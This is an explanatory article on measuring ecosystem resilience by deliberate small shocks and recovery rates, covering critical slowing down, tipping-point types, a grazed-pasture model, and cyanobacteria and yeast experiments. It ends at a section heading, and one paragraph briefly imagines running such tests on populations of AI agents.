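# Measuring resilience by deliberate perturbation and recovery rate

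## What a recovery test measures

A recovery test measures how quickly a system returns to normal after a small, deliberate disturbance. Much of the thinking behind the test comes from ecology, because lakes, pastures and fish stocks can collapse abruptly after years of looking healthy. Interest in the test rests on a mathematical prediction that a system recovers from small shocks more slowly as it nears collapse, because its tendency to return has to weaken to nothing before it can collapse. If the prediction holds in practice, the speed of recovery gives an estimate of the remaining margin of safety without anyone having to push the system close to collapse.

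In a hypothetical tank, the number of water fleas has stayed at 1,000 for months. An experimenter removes 100 of them and counts the rest every day. The shortfall drops from 100 to 37 after five days, 14 after ten and 5 after fifteen. It shrinks to the same fraction every five days, so it follows an exponential curve, x(t) = x₀e^(−λt), where x₀ is the initial shortfall of 100 and λ is the recovery rate. Plotting the natural logarithm of the shortfall against time gives a straight line with a slope of −λ, and here λ is 0.2 per day. The return time, 1/λ, is the time a small deviation takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial size, which is five days in this tank.

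Now suppose the experimenter cuts the daily food ration, waits until the population settles at 800, and removes 80. This time the shortfall takes twenty days to shrink to 37% of its starting size, so λ has dropped fourfold, to 0.05 per day. Someone who only counted the animals, without removing any, would see a smaller population that looked just as steady as before and would miss the drop in λ.

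The number of water fleas is the *state variable*, the quantity whose return the experimenter times. The food ration is a *driver*, or control parameter, which is a condition that changes slowly, if at all, and determines the level at which the population settles. That level, where births and deaths balance, is an *equilibrium*. Which quantity is the state variable and which is the driver depends partly on the modeller's question. Meyer (2015) makes this point in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* with a fishery model in which the trout population is the state variable and the carrying capacity of the environment is a parameter.

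Removing 100 animals is a *pulse*, a brief shock to the state variable, while permanently cutting the ration is a *press*, a lasting change in the driver. A recovery test uses a pulse and requires the driver to stay constant during recovery. If the ration keeps falling while the population recovers, the equilibrium moves too, so there is no fixed level to time the return to. Song, Renslow and colleagues (2015) raise this difficulty in *Integrating Ecological and Engineering Concepts of Resilience in Microbial Communities* for microbes that live through daily cycles, seasons or slow climate change, where it becomes unclear what their condition was before the disturbance.

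### Basins, tipping points and the ball in the valley

Some systems don't come back. Before 1930, fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of lake sturgeon, of herring in Lake Erie and of whitefish in Lake Huron, until each of these populations suddenly dropped. Fishing then eased off, but as Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, recounts, none of them showed any sign of returning to its earlier numbers. One explanation is that the fish had left their *basin of attraction*, which is the set of states from which a system returns to a given equilibrium. (For sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late, a long absence is less surprising.)

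Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, explain basins of attraction with the example of a raft carrying passengers and a heavy weight on its deck. If the passengers move a little, the raft only tilts. If they move too far, or all at once, it flips. The movements that don't flip the raft make up the basin of attraction of its upright position. Adding weight shrinks this basin. With enough weight, the raft flips whatever the passengers do, and it may do so with little warning, long before it would have sunk. The weight is the driver, the passengers' movements are pulses, and the load at which the upright position stops being stable is the *tipping point*.

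Some ecosystems stay in a changed state after the disturbance that changed them has ended. Shallow lakes are perhaps the best-documented case, according to Dakos (2011) in *Expecting the Unexpected*. With the same inflow of nutrients, a shallow lake can be either clear and full of underwater plants or turbid. In a clear lake, the plants hold down the sediment and help keep the water clear, which lets plants grow. In a turbid lake, loose sediment stops plants from settling while the nutrients feed floating algae. Ecologists call these self-maintaining conditions *alternative stable states*. When the nutrient load passes a threshold, the plants can no longer keep the water clear and the lake turns turbid. The plants don't return until the load falls to a second, lower threshold, and the gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

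These ideas are usually pictured as a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball's horizontal position is the value of the state variable, and the slope under it determines which way it moves and how fast. A valley floor is a stable equilibrium, the whole valley is its basin, and the hilltop between two valleys is an unstable equilibrium, where the slightest push sends the ball down one side or the other. A pulse moves the ball, while a press changes the shape of the landscape. As the driver approaches a tipping point, the valley gets shallower and the hilltop at its edge moves closer to the floor, until the two merge and the valley disappears. Mathematicians call this kind of tipping point a *fold bifurcation*.

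A one-line model that Meyer uses makes it possible to put numbers on the picture:

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here x is the state variable and μ the driver. At μ = 0 there are stable equilibria at x = −1 and x = 1, with an unstable one between them at 0. A system resting at −1 returns after any push to the right smaller than 1, and its recovery rate is 2. At μ = 0.3 the left-hand equilibrium has moved to about −0.79 and the unstable one to about −0.34. The system now returns only after pushes smaller than about 0.45, and its recovery rate is about 0.86. At μ ≈ 0.385 these two equilibria meet and vanish, the largest recoverable push and the recovery rate both reach zero, and the system moves to the remaining equilibrium on the right. Returning it to the left-hand side then requires lowering μ below −0.385, not just back to 0.3.

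One way the valley picture misleads is that its ball has no momentum, whereas a real ball would roll through the bottom and up the other side. *Climbing Escher's stairs* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer, 2020) compares the ball in the diagram to a marble in a very viscous fluid, which creeps to the lowest point and stops. But systems with two or more state variables often do overshoot. Holling's diagrams of predators and prey show both populations swinging above and below their equilibrium in ever smaller swings. The experimenter then has to estimate λ from the rate at which the swings shrink.

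A deeper problem is that systems with two or more variables usually have no such landscape. If x changes at rate f(x, y) and y at rate g(x, y), a surface whose slope gives both rates exists only where ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x, meaning that y affects the growth of x exactly as x affects the growth of y. Predators and prey fail this condition, since more prey is good for predators but more predators are bad for prey. A system that cycles forever can't have such a surface either, because the ball would have to roll downhill all the way round and end up where it started. Of the various mathematical repairs, Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, recommend a generalised surface called the quasi-potential for systems under constant random shocks. Basins and recovery rates can both be defined without a landscape.

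The recovery rate also gives no information about *resistance*, a system's ability to avoid being moved in the first place. Meyer argues that the shock comes from outside the model, so the steepness of the valley needn't have any bearing on how far the shock pushes the ball. For instance, the traits that limit the damage a fire does to vegetation are different from the traits that help it regrow over the following years.

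### Two meanings of resilience

In the example at μ = 0.3, the largest push the system survives is 0.45, and the rate at which it recovers from a small push is 0.86. Both numbers describe how well the system copes with shocks, and ecologists have called both resilience, which makes the literature confusing.

Holling, a Canadian ecologist, introduced the term "resilience" to ecology in a 1973 paper. He meant a system's ability to absorb changes and still persist, which is roughly the size of the push it can survive. He called the speed of return "stability", and argued that a system could have plenty of one and little of the other. His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests that is extremely rare for decades and then breaks out and kills most of the mature fir. Its numbers are very unstable, yet the budworm, the fir and the competing spruce and birch have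 all persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s.

In 1984 another ecologist, Stuart Pimm, used the word resilience for the speed of return, which had been called stability in 1973. In the definition that Meyer quotes, resilience is "how fast the variables return towards their equilibrium following a perturbation", and Pimm measured it by the reciprocal of the return time, which is λ. Most people now use the names from Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). *Ecological resilience* is the largest shock a system can take and still return, or the distance to the edge of its basin. *Engineering resilience* is resistance to disturbance together with speed of return, and in later use mostly just the speed. Holling traced the difference to the engineer's assumption of a single operating state. A device designed that way has no basin edge, so only the speed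 of return is left to measure. Holling thought that assumption was wrong for nature and argued for the ecological meaning.

Song and colleagues give bioreactors as an example of where the engineering meaning is useful. In these tanks, a few microbial species make a product under tight control. Collapse is unlikely, and quick recovery from minor upsets keeps the product consistent. For a wild microbial community, the amount of additional stress it can absorb before it fails matters more than its recovery speed. They also insist that any resilience figure be reported with the variable that recovers and what it recovers from. A community's species may shift a great deal after a shock while its output returns to normal, so recovery tests on species and on output can produce different results for the same tank.

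People who depend on a lake or a fishery mostly want to know its ecological resilience, which determines whether the next drought or pollution spill will push it into a different state. The direct way to measure this is to apply larger and larger shocks until the system fails to return, but that destroys the system being tested. The alternative is to work out the shape of the basin of attraction from a detailed model. Holling proposed two such measures in 1973, the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim, but acknowledged that they require an enormous amount of knowledge that ecologists will rarely have.

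Engineering resilience is much easier to measure. A small pulse is enough, the system recovers, and the experimenter needs no model of the basin. The pulse's exact size doesn't matter as long as it is small. *Return times and resilience*, the appendix to the raft paper, contains the formula for the time a deviation near an equilibrium takes to shrink to a given fraction of its initial size. That time depends only on λ and the fraction. The experimenter can therefore check whether a pulse is small enough by comparing two sizes. Removing 5% of the population and removing 10% should give the same recovery rate, and if they don't, the larger pulse was probably too large.

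Recovery speed matters in itself when shocks come one after another, because a system that recovers quickly is back near equilibrium before the next one arrives. Meyer makes this point in response to the tendency to treat recovery rates as irrelevant to ecological resilience. But λ is mainly worth measuring as a proxy for the size of the basin. In Meyer's model, both shrink as μ rises, and if real systems behave the same way, a series of harmless tests will show the margin of safety shrinking.

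The method's weak point is that a recovery rate describes how a system behaves near equilibrium, which may not show how it behaves near the edge of its basin, the range of states from which it can return. Ludwig and colleagues tie the loss of resilience to slow movement near that edge, where a system pushed most of the way out lingers before it returns. Their appendix warns against concluding that a system will withstand large shocks because it is stable under small ones. Some cases support this warning, such as the Caribbean reefs that seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981 and lost their corals to algae a few years later.

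### Active tests and passive indicators

A recovery test is an *active* method, because someone causes the shock and knows when it happened and how big it was. The more common approach is to leave the system alone and study its natural fluctuations. Every system is subject to small random shocks, such as weather and chance deaths. If it recovers slowly, today's deviation is still there tomorrow, so successive measurements resemble each other more (higher autocorrelation). The effects of new shocks also add to those of old ones, so the fluctuations get larger (higher variance). These statistics are *passive indicators*. They require only regular measurement and carry no risk to the system, but slowing has to be inferred from them. Variance also goes up when the weather gets rougher, for example, and an observer who didn't cause the shocks may not be able to tell the difference. Estimating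 either statistic well also takes a long record, and the system may tip before the record is long enough.

Researchers can rarely test whether a large ecosystem has a tipping point by pushing it past one. Ludwig and colleagues discuss the Baltic Sea, which may be approaching a shift to murkier water and less valuable fish as phosphorus accumulates. They note that there is only one Baltic, and nobody would deliberately cause the shift to find out whether it can happen.

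An *agent population*, meaning many AI agents that interact with one another, is easier to experiment on than a lake. The agents are mostly programs built on language models, and the state variable might be the share of tasks they complete, with the number of agents competing for the same tools as a driver. An operator could pause a tenth of the agents for an hour and time the recovery, or save the state of the whole population, make fifty copies, give each a different shock and delete them afterwards. Some of the shocks could be large enough to wreck a copy, which would measure ecological resilience directly. No lake manager could accept wrecking the lake to measure this. Operators might be able to use tests like these to estimate how far a population is from instability, instead of waiting for warning signs in its ordinary behaviour. That depends on whether agent populations settle into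 an equilibrium at all, whether their recovery slows before they fail, and whether a copy cut off from real users and live websites behaves enough like the original.

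## Theory: why recovery slows near a tipping point

The prediction that recovery slows before a collapse follows from a short calculation that applies to almost any system whose state changes smoothly over time. Suppose the driver is constant and a state variable x changes at a rate that depends only on its present value, dx/dt = f(x). At an equilibrium x*, the state does not change, so f(x*) = 0. A pulse moves the system to x* + u, where u is a small deviation. Since x* is constant, du/dt = f(x* + u).

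Over a short enough distance a smooth curve is almost a straight line. For small u, then, f(x* + u) is approximately f(x*) + f′(x*)u, where f′(x*) is the slope of f at the equilibrium. The first term is zero, which leaves

du/dt ≈ f′(x*)u

The deviation changes in proportion to its own size, and the solution is u(t) = u₀e^(f′(x*)t). If the slope is negative, the deviation shrinks exponentially, and the recovery rate is

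λ = −f′(x*)

If the slope is positive, the deviation grows and the equilibrium is unstable. The straight-line approximation ignores terms in u² and higher powers, so the pulse has to be small.

A graph of f against x shows why λ must be zero at a fold. Equilibria are the points where the curve crosses zero. At a stable equilibrium, the curve crosses from positive to negative, because x must rise when it is too low and fall when it is too high. At the unstable equilibrium on the edge of the basin, the curve crosses from negative to positive. As the driver approaches the fold, the curve shifts and the two crossings move together. When they meet, the curve just touches the zero line, so its slope there is zero, and so is λ. Because the slope changes continuously with the driver, λ must shrink gradually to zero. This shrinking is called *critical slowing down*.

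*Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) reports that Wissel proved in 1984 that recovery slows to zero at such thresholds in all continuous differential equations. It also gives an intuitive explanation that doesn't depend on the fold. Whenever an equilibrium switches from stable to unstable, it is neither at the moment of switching, so it neither attracts nor repels nearby states, and small deviations don't decay.

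A proof about the threshold itself doesn't show how early the slowing becomes noticeable. Van Nes and Scheffer looked for the slowing in six ecological models, including a grazed pasture, nutrient recycling in a lake, water plants in a shallow lake and a pair of interacting species. Three of the models have folds, and the other three have a kind of threshold at which a species typically goes extinct. They also simulated a recovery test with a 10% pulse. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) report in their review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, that the slowing in models like these typically starts far from the threshold. This early start makes the slowing potentially useful as a measurement.

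With several state variables, the slope becomes a matrix of slopes that describes how each variable's rate of change depends on all the variables. A small deviation is a mixture of components that decay at different rates. The slowest rate reaches zero at the tipping point, and *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) defines the return rate as this slowest rate, which is the leading eigenvalue with its sign reversed.

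Stopping the count too early can overestimate λ. Suppose half of a 100-animal shortfall decays at 1 per day and the other half at 0.1 per day. After one day the shortfall is about 64, which gives an apparent recovery rate of 0.45 per day, more than four times the true λ of 0.1. After ten days the fast half has gone, 18 animals are still missing, and the shortfall decays at 0.1 per day from then on.

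### The fold and other tipping points

The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = μ − x²

For positive μ it has equilibria at x = √μ and x = −√μ. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x, so the upper equilibrium is stable, with λ = 2√μ, and the lower one is unstable. The distance between them, which is the largest downward push the system survives, is also 2√μ. Here μ is itself the margin of safety, and the system tips when μ falls to zero. (In Meyer's model, the driver μ had to rise to reach the tipping point.)

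At μ = 0 the equation becomes dx/dt = −x². A small upward push x₀ still decays, but as x₀/(1 + x₀t), which is slower than any exponential. After a downward push, the system never returns to x = 0.

Any system close to a fold behaves like this equation after a suitable change of variables. If the fold is written as dx/dt = aμ − bx², with positive constants a and b, the recovery rate λ is b times the distance to the basin edge, rather than equal to it. So near a fold, engineering and ecological resilience are proportional, with a constant that differs from system to system. Wagener (2013), in *Regime shifts*, derives the same link for systems that change in discrete steps, and notes that mechanical engineers have long known a version of it. For example, a metal strut rings at a lower and lower note as its load approaches the point of buckling.

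The square root makes a fold awkward to detect early. When half the margin has gone, λ has dropped by only 29%. When 90% has gone, λ is still at 32% of its original value, and it loses all the rest in the last tenth of the way. Other tipping points behave differently. If m is the remaining margin and λ is proportional to m^α near the threshold, Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, calls α the *recovery exponent*. It is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for the other three common types:

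| Tipping point | Simplest equation | Recovery rate | Distance to basin edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = m − x² | 2√m | 2√m |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = −mx + x² | m | m |
| Pitchfork (abrupt form) | dx/dt = −mx + x³ | m | √m |
| Hopf (abrupt form) | dr/dt = −mr + r³ | m | √m |

In a *transcritical* bifurcation, two equilibria cross and swap stability. It is common in biology because a species or disease that is absent stays absent, so zero is always an equilibrium. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) gives the start of an epidemic as an example. If each case causes new infections at a rate of 0.1 per day and stops being infectious at a rate of 0.2 per day, a few imported cases die away at a rate λ equal to the difference, 0.1 per day. If the infection rate rises to 0.15, λ halves to 0.05. At 0.2 the cases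 no longer die away, and above that they multiply.

A *pitchfork* bifurcation occurs in systems with a symmetry, where two new equilibria branch off from the old one, one on each side. In a *Hopf* bifurcation, the system loses stability and starts to oscillate. The r in the table is the size of these swings. Near a Hopf bifurcation, a pulse sets off a long series of swings, which die down more slowly the closer the system is to the bifurcation. Kuehn points out that the fold and the Hopf are the only types to expect when one driver changes and the equations have no special structure.

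The last column of the table shows why λ can mislead as a stand-in for the size of the basin. In the abrupt pitchfork and Hopf cases, λ can fall to a hundredth of its value while the basin shrinks only to a tenth. *Early warning of critical transitions* (Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues, 2026) stresses that both types also have gradual forms with exactly the same λ, so slowing alone doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

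### A worked example: the grazed pasture

The grazing model makes these relationships concrete in an equation that nobody designed to have a tidy fold. Robert May, a theoretical ecologist, discussed it in 1977, and both van Nes and Scheffer and the later review use it:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

X is the amount of vegetation. The first term is growth, which slows as the vegetation approaches the 10 units the land can carry. The second is the amount the animals eat, which is small when plants are sparse and levels off at a maximum of c when they are plentiful. The driver is c, the grazing pressure.

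Setting growth equal to consumption and dividing by X gives the equilibria other than bare ground:

X³ − 10X² + (1 + 10c)X − 10 = 0

At c = 2.0 this factorises into (X − 2)(X² − 8X + 5) = 0. The solutions are a green pasture at X = 7.32, an overgrazed one at 0.68, and an unstable equilibrium at 2.00 that separates their basins. Taking the slope of the original equation gives the recovery rate, λ = X/5 − 1 + 2cX/(X² + 1)², which is 0.47 for the green pasture. The same steps at other grazing pressures give:

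| Grazing pressure c | Green pasture X | Unstable equilibrium | Distance to basin edge | λ | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | none | – | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 8.20 | none | – | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 5.32 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 2.15 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 26 |

The fold is at c ≈ 2.604. Beyond it, the green pasture is no longer an equilibrium and the vegetation drops to less than half a unit. To get the green pasture back, the farmer has to reduce c below about 1.79, where the overgrazed state disappears at a second fold.

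Between c = 2.0 and c = 2.5 the vegetation falls by 20%, which a farmer might put down to a dry year, but the recovery rate λ falls by 59%. The distance to the basin edge falls by almost the same proportion, 60%, so in this model λ tracks ecological resilience well over a wide range, not just near the fold. Recovery is already slowing at c = 1.0 and 1.5, even though the pasture still recovers from any loss short of total destruction.

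In a real test, the pulse must be large enough to have a measurable effect. Removing 10% of the vegetation at c = 2.5 and timing its return to 37% of the initial shortfall gives a recovery rate of 0.157. This is below the true value of 0.192 because the pull back towards equilibrium weakens nearer the edge of the basin. A 5% pulse gives 0.175. The difference between the two results shows that the pulses are too large, but extending a straight line through the two points to a pulse of zero gives a corrected rate of 0.193.

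A 10% pulse that is harmless at c = 2.5 makes the pasture collapse at c = 2.6, where grazing is 4% higher. At c = 2.6, the pulse reduces the vegetation from 5.00 to 4.50, which is below the unstable equilibrium at 4.56.

### Extrapolating to the threshold

Near a fold, the recovery rate λ is proportional to the square root of the margin (the driver's distance from the tipping point), so λ² is proportional to the margin itself. Two recovery tests at known values of the driver are therefore enough to estimate the tipping point without reaching it. On a plot of λ² against the driver, a straight line through the two results reaches zero at the estimated tipping point.

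For the pasture, the tests at c = 2.0 and c = 2.5 give λ² = 0.224 and 0.037. The line through these points reaches zero at c = 2.60, almost exactly the true threshold. Using λ instead of λ² gives 2.84. A farmer at c = 2.5 who used λ would expect that grazing pressure could rise by another 0.34 before the threshold, when the real margin is 0.10.

The opposite mistake can occur if the threshold is transcritical. In that case λ itself falls along a straight line, so extrapolating λ² makes the threshold look too close. With tests at margins of 2 and 1, for example, it gives a remaining margin of 1/3 instead of 1. Someone who doesn't know which type of tipping point is ahead can therefore treat the λ² estimate as the more cautious of the two.

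Even at a fold, λ² follows a straight line only near the threshold. In Meyer's model, extending a straight line through the values of λ² at μ = 0 and μ = 0.3 gives a tipping point of 0.367, slightly below the actual 0.385. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), which deals with a system of ocean currents, explains that the graph of λ² bends downwards in models of this form, so a straight line always reaches zero too soon. This error is on the safe side, but it may not be in other systems.

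Measurement error is a bigger problem, especially when the tests take place far from the threshold, before the system is in much danger. Perfect measurements of the pasture at c = 1.0 and c = 1.5 would put the fold at 2.57, which is still very accurate. But if the second recovery rate is 10% too high, the estimate rises to 3.86, and if it is 10% too low, the estimate falls to 2.12. When the tests are at c = 2.0 and c = 2.5 instead, the same errors in the second rate only move the estimate between 2.58 and 2.62.

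Random shocks can also tip the system before the driver reaches the threshold. In one of Wagener's simulations of a fold with strong noise, a square-root curve fitted to the early estimates predicted a collapse at about time step 2,500, but a run of shocks pushed the system out of its basin at about step 2,150. The extrapolation estimates when the basin will disappear, but shocks can push the system out well before then, when the basin is small.

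Finally, recovery tests take longer as the threshold approaches. Suppose μ in the simple fold equation falls steadily at a rate s. The time left is μ/s and the return time is 1/(2√μ). They become equal when μ = (s/2)^(2/3), which is about 0.006 if s is 0.001. Below this value, the equilibrium vanishes before a pulse has time to decay, so no recovery test can finish. The state also lags behind its moving equilibrium here, so the jump comes slightly after the fold. Kuehn gives the size of this delay, which also grows as s^(2/3).

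### The same slowing in undisturbed fluctuations

The formulas behind the passive indicators come from the same straight-line approximation with random shocks added:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the deviation from equilibrium, dW is a stream of small, independent random shocks, and σ is their strength. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

Take two measurements separated by a time Δt. In the interval, recovery shrinks the first deviation to e^(−λΔt) of its size, and new shocks add something unrelated to it. The correlation between successive measurements, or *lag-1 autocorrelation*, is therefore

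ρ = e^(−λΔt)

which approaches 1 as λ approaches zero. For the variance V, the average squared deviation, the argument is a balance. Recovery shrinks deviations at rate λ and their squares at rate 2λ, so V loses 2λV per unit of time. The shocks add σ². The two cancel when

V = σ²/2λ

which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

In the tank of water fleas, where λ dropped from 0.2 to 0.05 per day, daily counts would show autocorrelation rising from 0.82 to 0.95 and variance quadrupling. In Scheffer and colleagues' noisy simulation of the grazing model, the correlation between successive states rises from 0.76 when the population fluctuates around 7.7 to 0.90 when it fluctuates around 5.85. Converting these correlations to recovery rates with the formula for ρ gives a 2.6-fold slowing. This passive estimate, made without disturbing the system, is close to the 2.8-fold slowing calculated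 directly from the model's equation for the same two population sizes.

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation depend on conditions that can be guaranteed in a simulation but often not in nature. Rougher weather also raises the variance. Doubling σ in the tank would quadruple it, just as the fourfold drop in λ did. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, but both formulas assume that the system fluctuates around a constant average. As *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) points out, a seasonal cycle can therefore distort both measures. Proverbio and colleagues add that the formulas hold for shocks that are independent from one moment to the next. If bad weather lasts for weeks, successive counts resemble each other whether or not recovery has slowed.

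Autocorrelation is also an imprecise measure of λ near a tipping point, where precision matters. An observer who estimates an autocorrelation of 0.97 instead of 0.95 from the tank's daily counts will put λ at 0.03 instead of 0.05. Longer records reduce this error but introduce another if the driver is changing. Wagener simulated a slow approach to a fold and estimated autocorrelation in windows of 2,500 time steps. The estimates rose but lagged far behind the true value, because each window averaged over a long stretch of earlier conditions, farther from the fold. With windows of 250 steps, the true value mostly stayed within the error bars, but the bars were much wider. Removing the slow trend from each window, a normal first step, also removes some of the correlation. This makes the estimated tipping point too late, according to *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before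 tipping points* (2025).

A recovery test avoids the confusion between σ and λ because σ doesn't appear in the formula for the return. Background noise still blurs the measurement, especially near the threshold, where natural fluctuations grow while the pulse has to stay small.

### Why one recovery rate is not enough

A recovery rate has units of one over time, so whether 0.2 per day is high or low depends on how fast the system's processes run. Algae can divide within a day and a forest takes decades to regrow, so a healthy forest will recover more slowly than a pond on the verge of collapse.

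In the grazing model, the recovery rate depends on how fast plants grow and animals eat, as well as on how close the pasture is to collapse. If both processes are ten times slower in a second pasture, both terms of the equation shrink by the same factor. The equilibria, basins and tipping point therefore stay where they were, at the same ratio of grazing to growth, and only λ changes. At the equivalent of c = 2.0, the slow pasture has a recovery rate of 0.047, a quarter of the fast pasture's rate at c = 2.5. Ranking the two by recovery rate would wrongly suggest that the slow pasture is closer to collapse, when it is much further away.

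Comparing tests within one system removes the problem. In both pastures, λ falls by 59% as grazing rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and extrapolating λ² gives 2.60, because the common factor cancels. The unknown constant b that links recovery rate to basin size near a fold also cancels if it stays roughly the same between tests. A series of tests on one lake or population is therefore more useful than a single measurement, even a very precise one.

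The comparison requires that the general pace of the system stay the same between tests. Warmth speeds up growth and feeding in many organisms. If a warm spell doubled every rate in the pasture during the second test, λ at c = 2.5 would be 0.38 instead of 0.19, and the extrapolated threshold would move from 2.60 to 3.47. A cold spell would slow recovery and produce a false alarm. An experimenter can guard against both errors by running every test at the same temperature, or by running the same test on a control population whose driver hasn't changed.

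## Laboratory populations pushed towards collapse

To test whether recovery tests are accurate, an experimenter needs a system with a known tipping point and the freedom to push it past that point. Microbes suit this work. Yeast can go through ten generations in a day, dozens of identical cultures fit on one plastic plate, and losing a few does no harm. Most of the evidence comes from two organisms, cyanobacteria that shade one another from strong light and yeast that share the sugar they release. Both rely on crowding to survive harsh conditions, so a population that becomes too sparse collapses.

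### Cyanobacteria under rising light

Cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) live by photosynthesis, but strong light damages the cell machinery that carries it out (*photoinhibition*). In a dense culture, the cells nearest the lamp shade those behind them, so the population can survive light that would kill a sparse one. When the light becomes too strong even for a dense culture, some of the biomass disappears, and the remaining cells receive more light, which causes further loss.

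Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, used this feedback to look for critical slowing down in a living population. They drove a culture towards a critical light level and gave it small shocks along the way. The usual shock in such a culture is a dilution, which washes out some of the cells. In the cyanobacteria data that Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, the experimenters worked out the density from the amount of light that the culture absorbed. Each thin layer absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the light behind a vessel of thickness D is

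I_back = I_in e^(−kAD)

where I_in is the light from the lamp, A is the biomass and k is a constant. A sensor behind the vessel therefore gives A without anyone having to take a sample. After a dilution, the recovery rate is the slope of the logarithm of the shortfall against time, as in the tank of water fleas.

Veraart and colleagues found that recovery from small shocks slowed over a wide range of conditions as the culture approached the critical light level. The autocorrelation of the culture's subtle fluctuations also rose.

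A model of such a culture shows where the slowing comes from. Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, describe the biomass by

dA/dt = (P − l)A

where P is the growth rate averaged over the thickness of the vessel and l is the rate at which cells wash out, 0.4 per day. Adding a little biomass has the same effect as adding a thin, dark layer at the back. If the cells there grow more slowly than they wash out, the extra biomass disappears, and the recovery rate is the difference:

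λ = l − P_back

As the lamp gets brighter, more light reaches the back of the vessel and the cells there grow faster, so λ falls. At the tipping point they grow exactly as fast as they wash out, and λ is zero. Solving the model with its published settings gives these values, with light in micromoles of photons per square metre per second and biomass in grams per cubic metre:

| Light | Stable biomass | Unstable equilibrium | Distance to basin edge | λ per day | Return time (days) |
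|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19.5 | 1.2 | 18.2 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 600 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 800 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 17 |

The tipping point is at about 1,047, though a real culture's threshold may differ because it depends on the settings. Between 600 and 1,000, the biomass hardly changes, while λ falls by two-thirds and the distance to the basin edge by 71%.

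The table also helps explain why Veraart and colleagues thought that random fluctuations make it impossible to predict when a collapse will happen. At a light level of 800, the culture in the model survives any sudden loss smaller than 47%. At 1,000, a loss of 21% is enough to destroy it, so it could collapse there or survive until 1,040, depending on when the next loss that large occurs. They suggested instead using slow recovery to rank systems broadly from resilient to fragile. Their evidence most directly supports ranking a single population under different conditions, which is what they measured. Ranking different systems is riskier because some, like the slow pasture in the grazing model, recover slowly even when they are safe.

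A fast change in the driver can also cause collapse before the tipping point is reached. At a light level of 100, the culture in the model settles at 6.2 grams per cubic metre, well below the 11.6 it needs to survive at 800. If the light rises slowly, the culture has time to grow denser. Van der Bolt and van Nes found that it collapses if the light rises from 100 to 800 at more than about 50 units a day.

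### Yeast that share their sugar

One weakness of the cyanobacteria experiment was that its critical light level came from a model. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that nobody had located it directly by experiment. Nor had anyone directly located the tipping point in an earlier study of water fleas in a deteriorating environment, where the population probably dwindled through a transcritical bifurcation instead of collapsing at a fold. Dai and colleagues therefore set out to map a fold in a living population and then look for slowing as the population approached it.

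The experiments used budding yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell benefits from sugar its neighbours have released. The growth rate per cell is about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones, but it falls at high densities as the cells compete for food. Ecologists call the disadvantage of being sparse an *Allee effect*. When it is strong enough to make a sparse population shrink, the population has a critical density below which it dies out.

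Every day the experimenters moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 survives, so the population has to double 9.6 times before the next transfer to recover its size. At 1,400 it has to double 10.5 times. The dilution factor is the driver, and it works like a death rate the experimenters can set.

To map the basins, Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities and followed them for six days. Those that started above a critical density converged on a stable level, and those that started below it went extinct. Near the critical density, some cultures survived while identical ones died out. They found both equilibria by plotting the ratio of each day's density to the previous day's, since this ratio is 1 where the population neither grows nor shrinks.

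Repeating this at eight dilution factors produced the whole diagram. At 250, every population reached the stable level. From about 500 to 1,600, a population could persist or go extinct, depending on its starting density. As the dilution factor increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met and extinction was the only possible outcome.

Dai and colleagues then let cultures settle at their stable densities and tracked at least 46 of them for five days at each dilution factor. Closer to the fold, the fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer. Their standard deviation more than doubled, and its ratio to the mean more than quadrupled. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the return time 1/λ, rose from less than two days to more than a week. The return time itself, which they estimated by fitting an exponential curve to the populations' approach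 to equilibrium, also clearly increased. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are that some theorists had proposed as another warning sign, did not change systematically.

The researchers also tested vulnerability directly by exposing cultures at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750 and 825 to medium with 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. All four dilution factors were far from the tipping point. The populations recovered at the lower dilution factors, but at the higher ones the shock pushed them below the critical density and they went extinct.

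The passive indicators changed late. Fluctuations began to grow substantially only at a dilution factor of around 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly only above 1,200. By then, a salt shock of this strength would already have been fatal. The mapped diagram shows that the basin had been shrinking all along, so steady passive indicators in this yeast didn't mean that it could survive a large shock.

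### Forecasting the collapse from both sides

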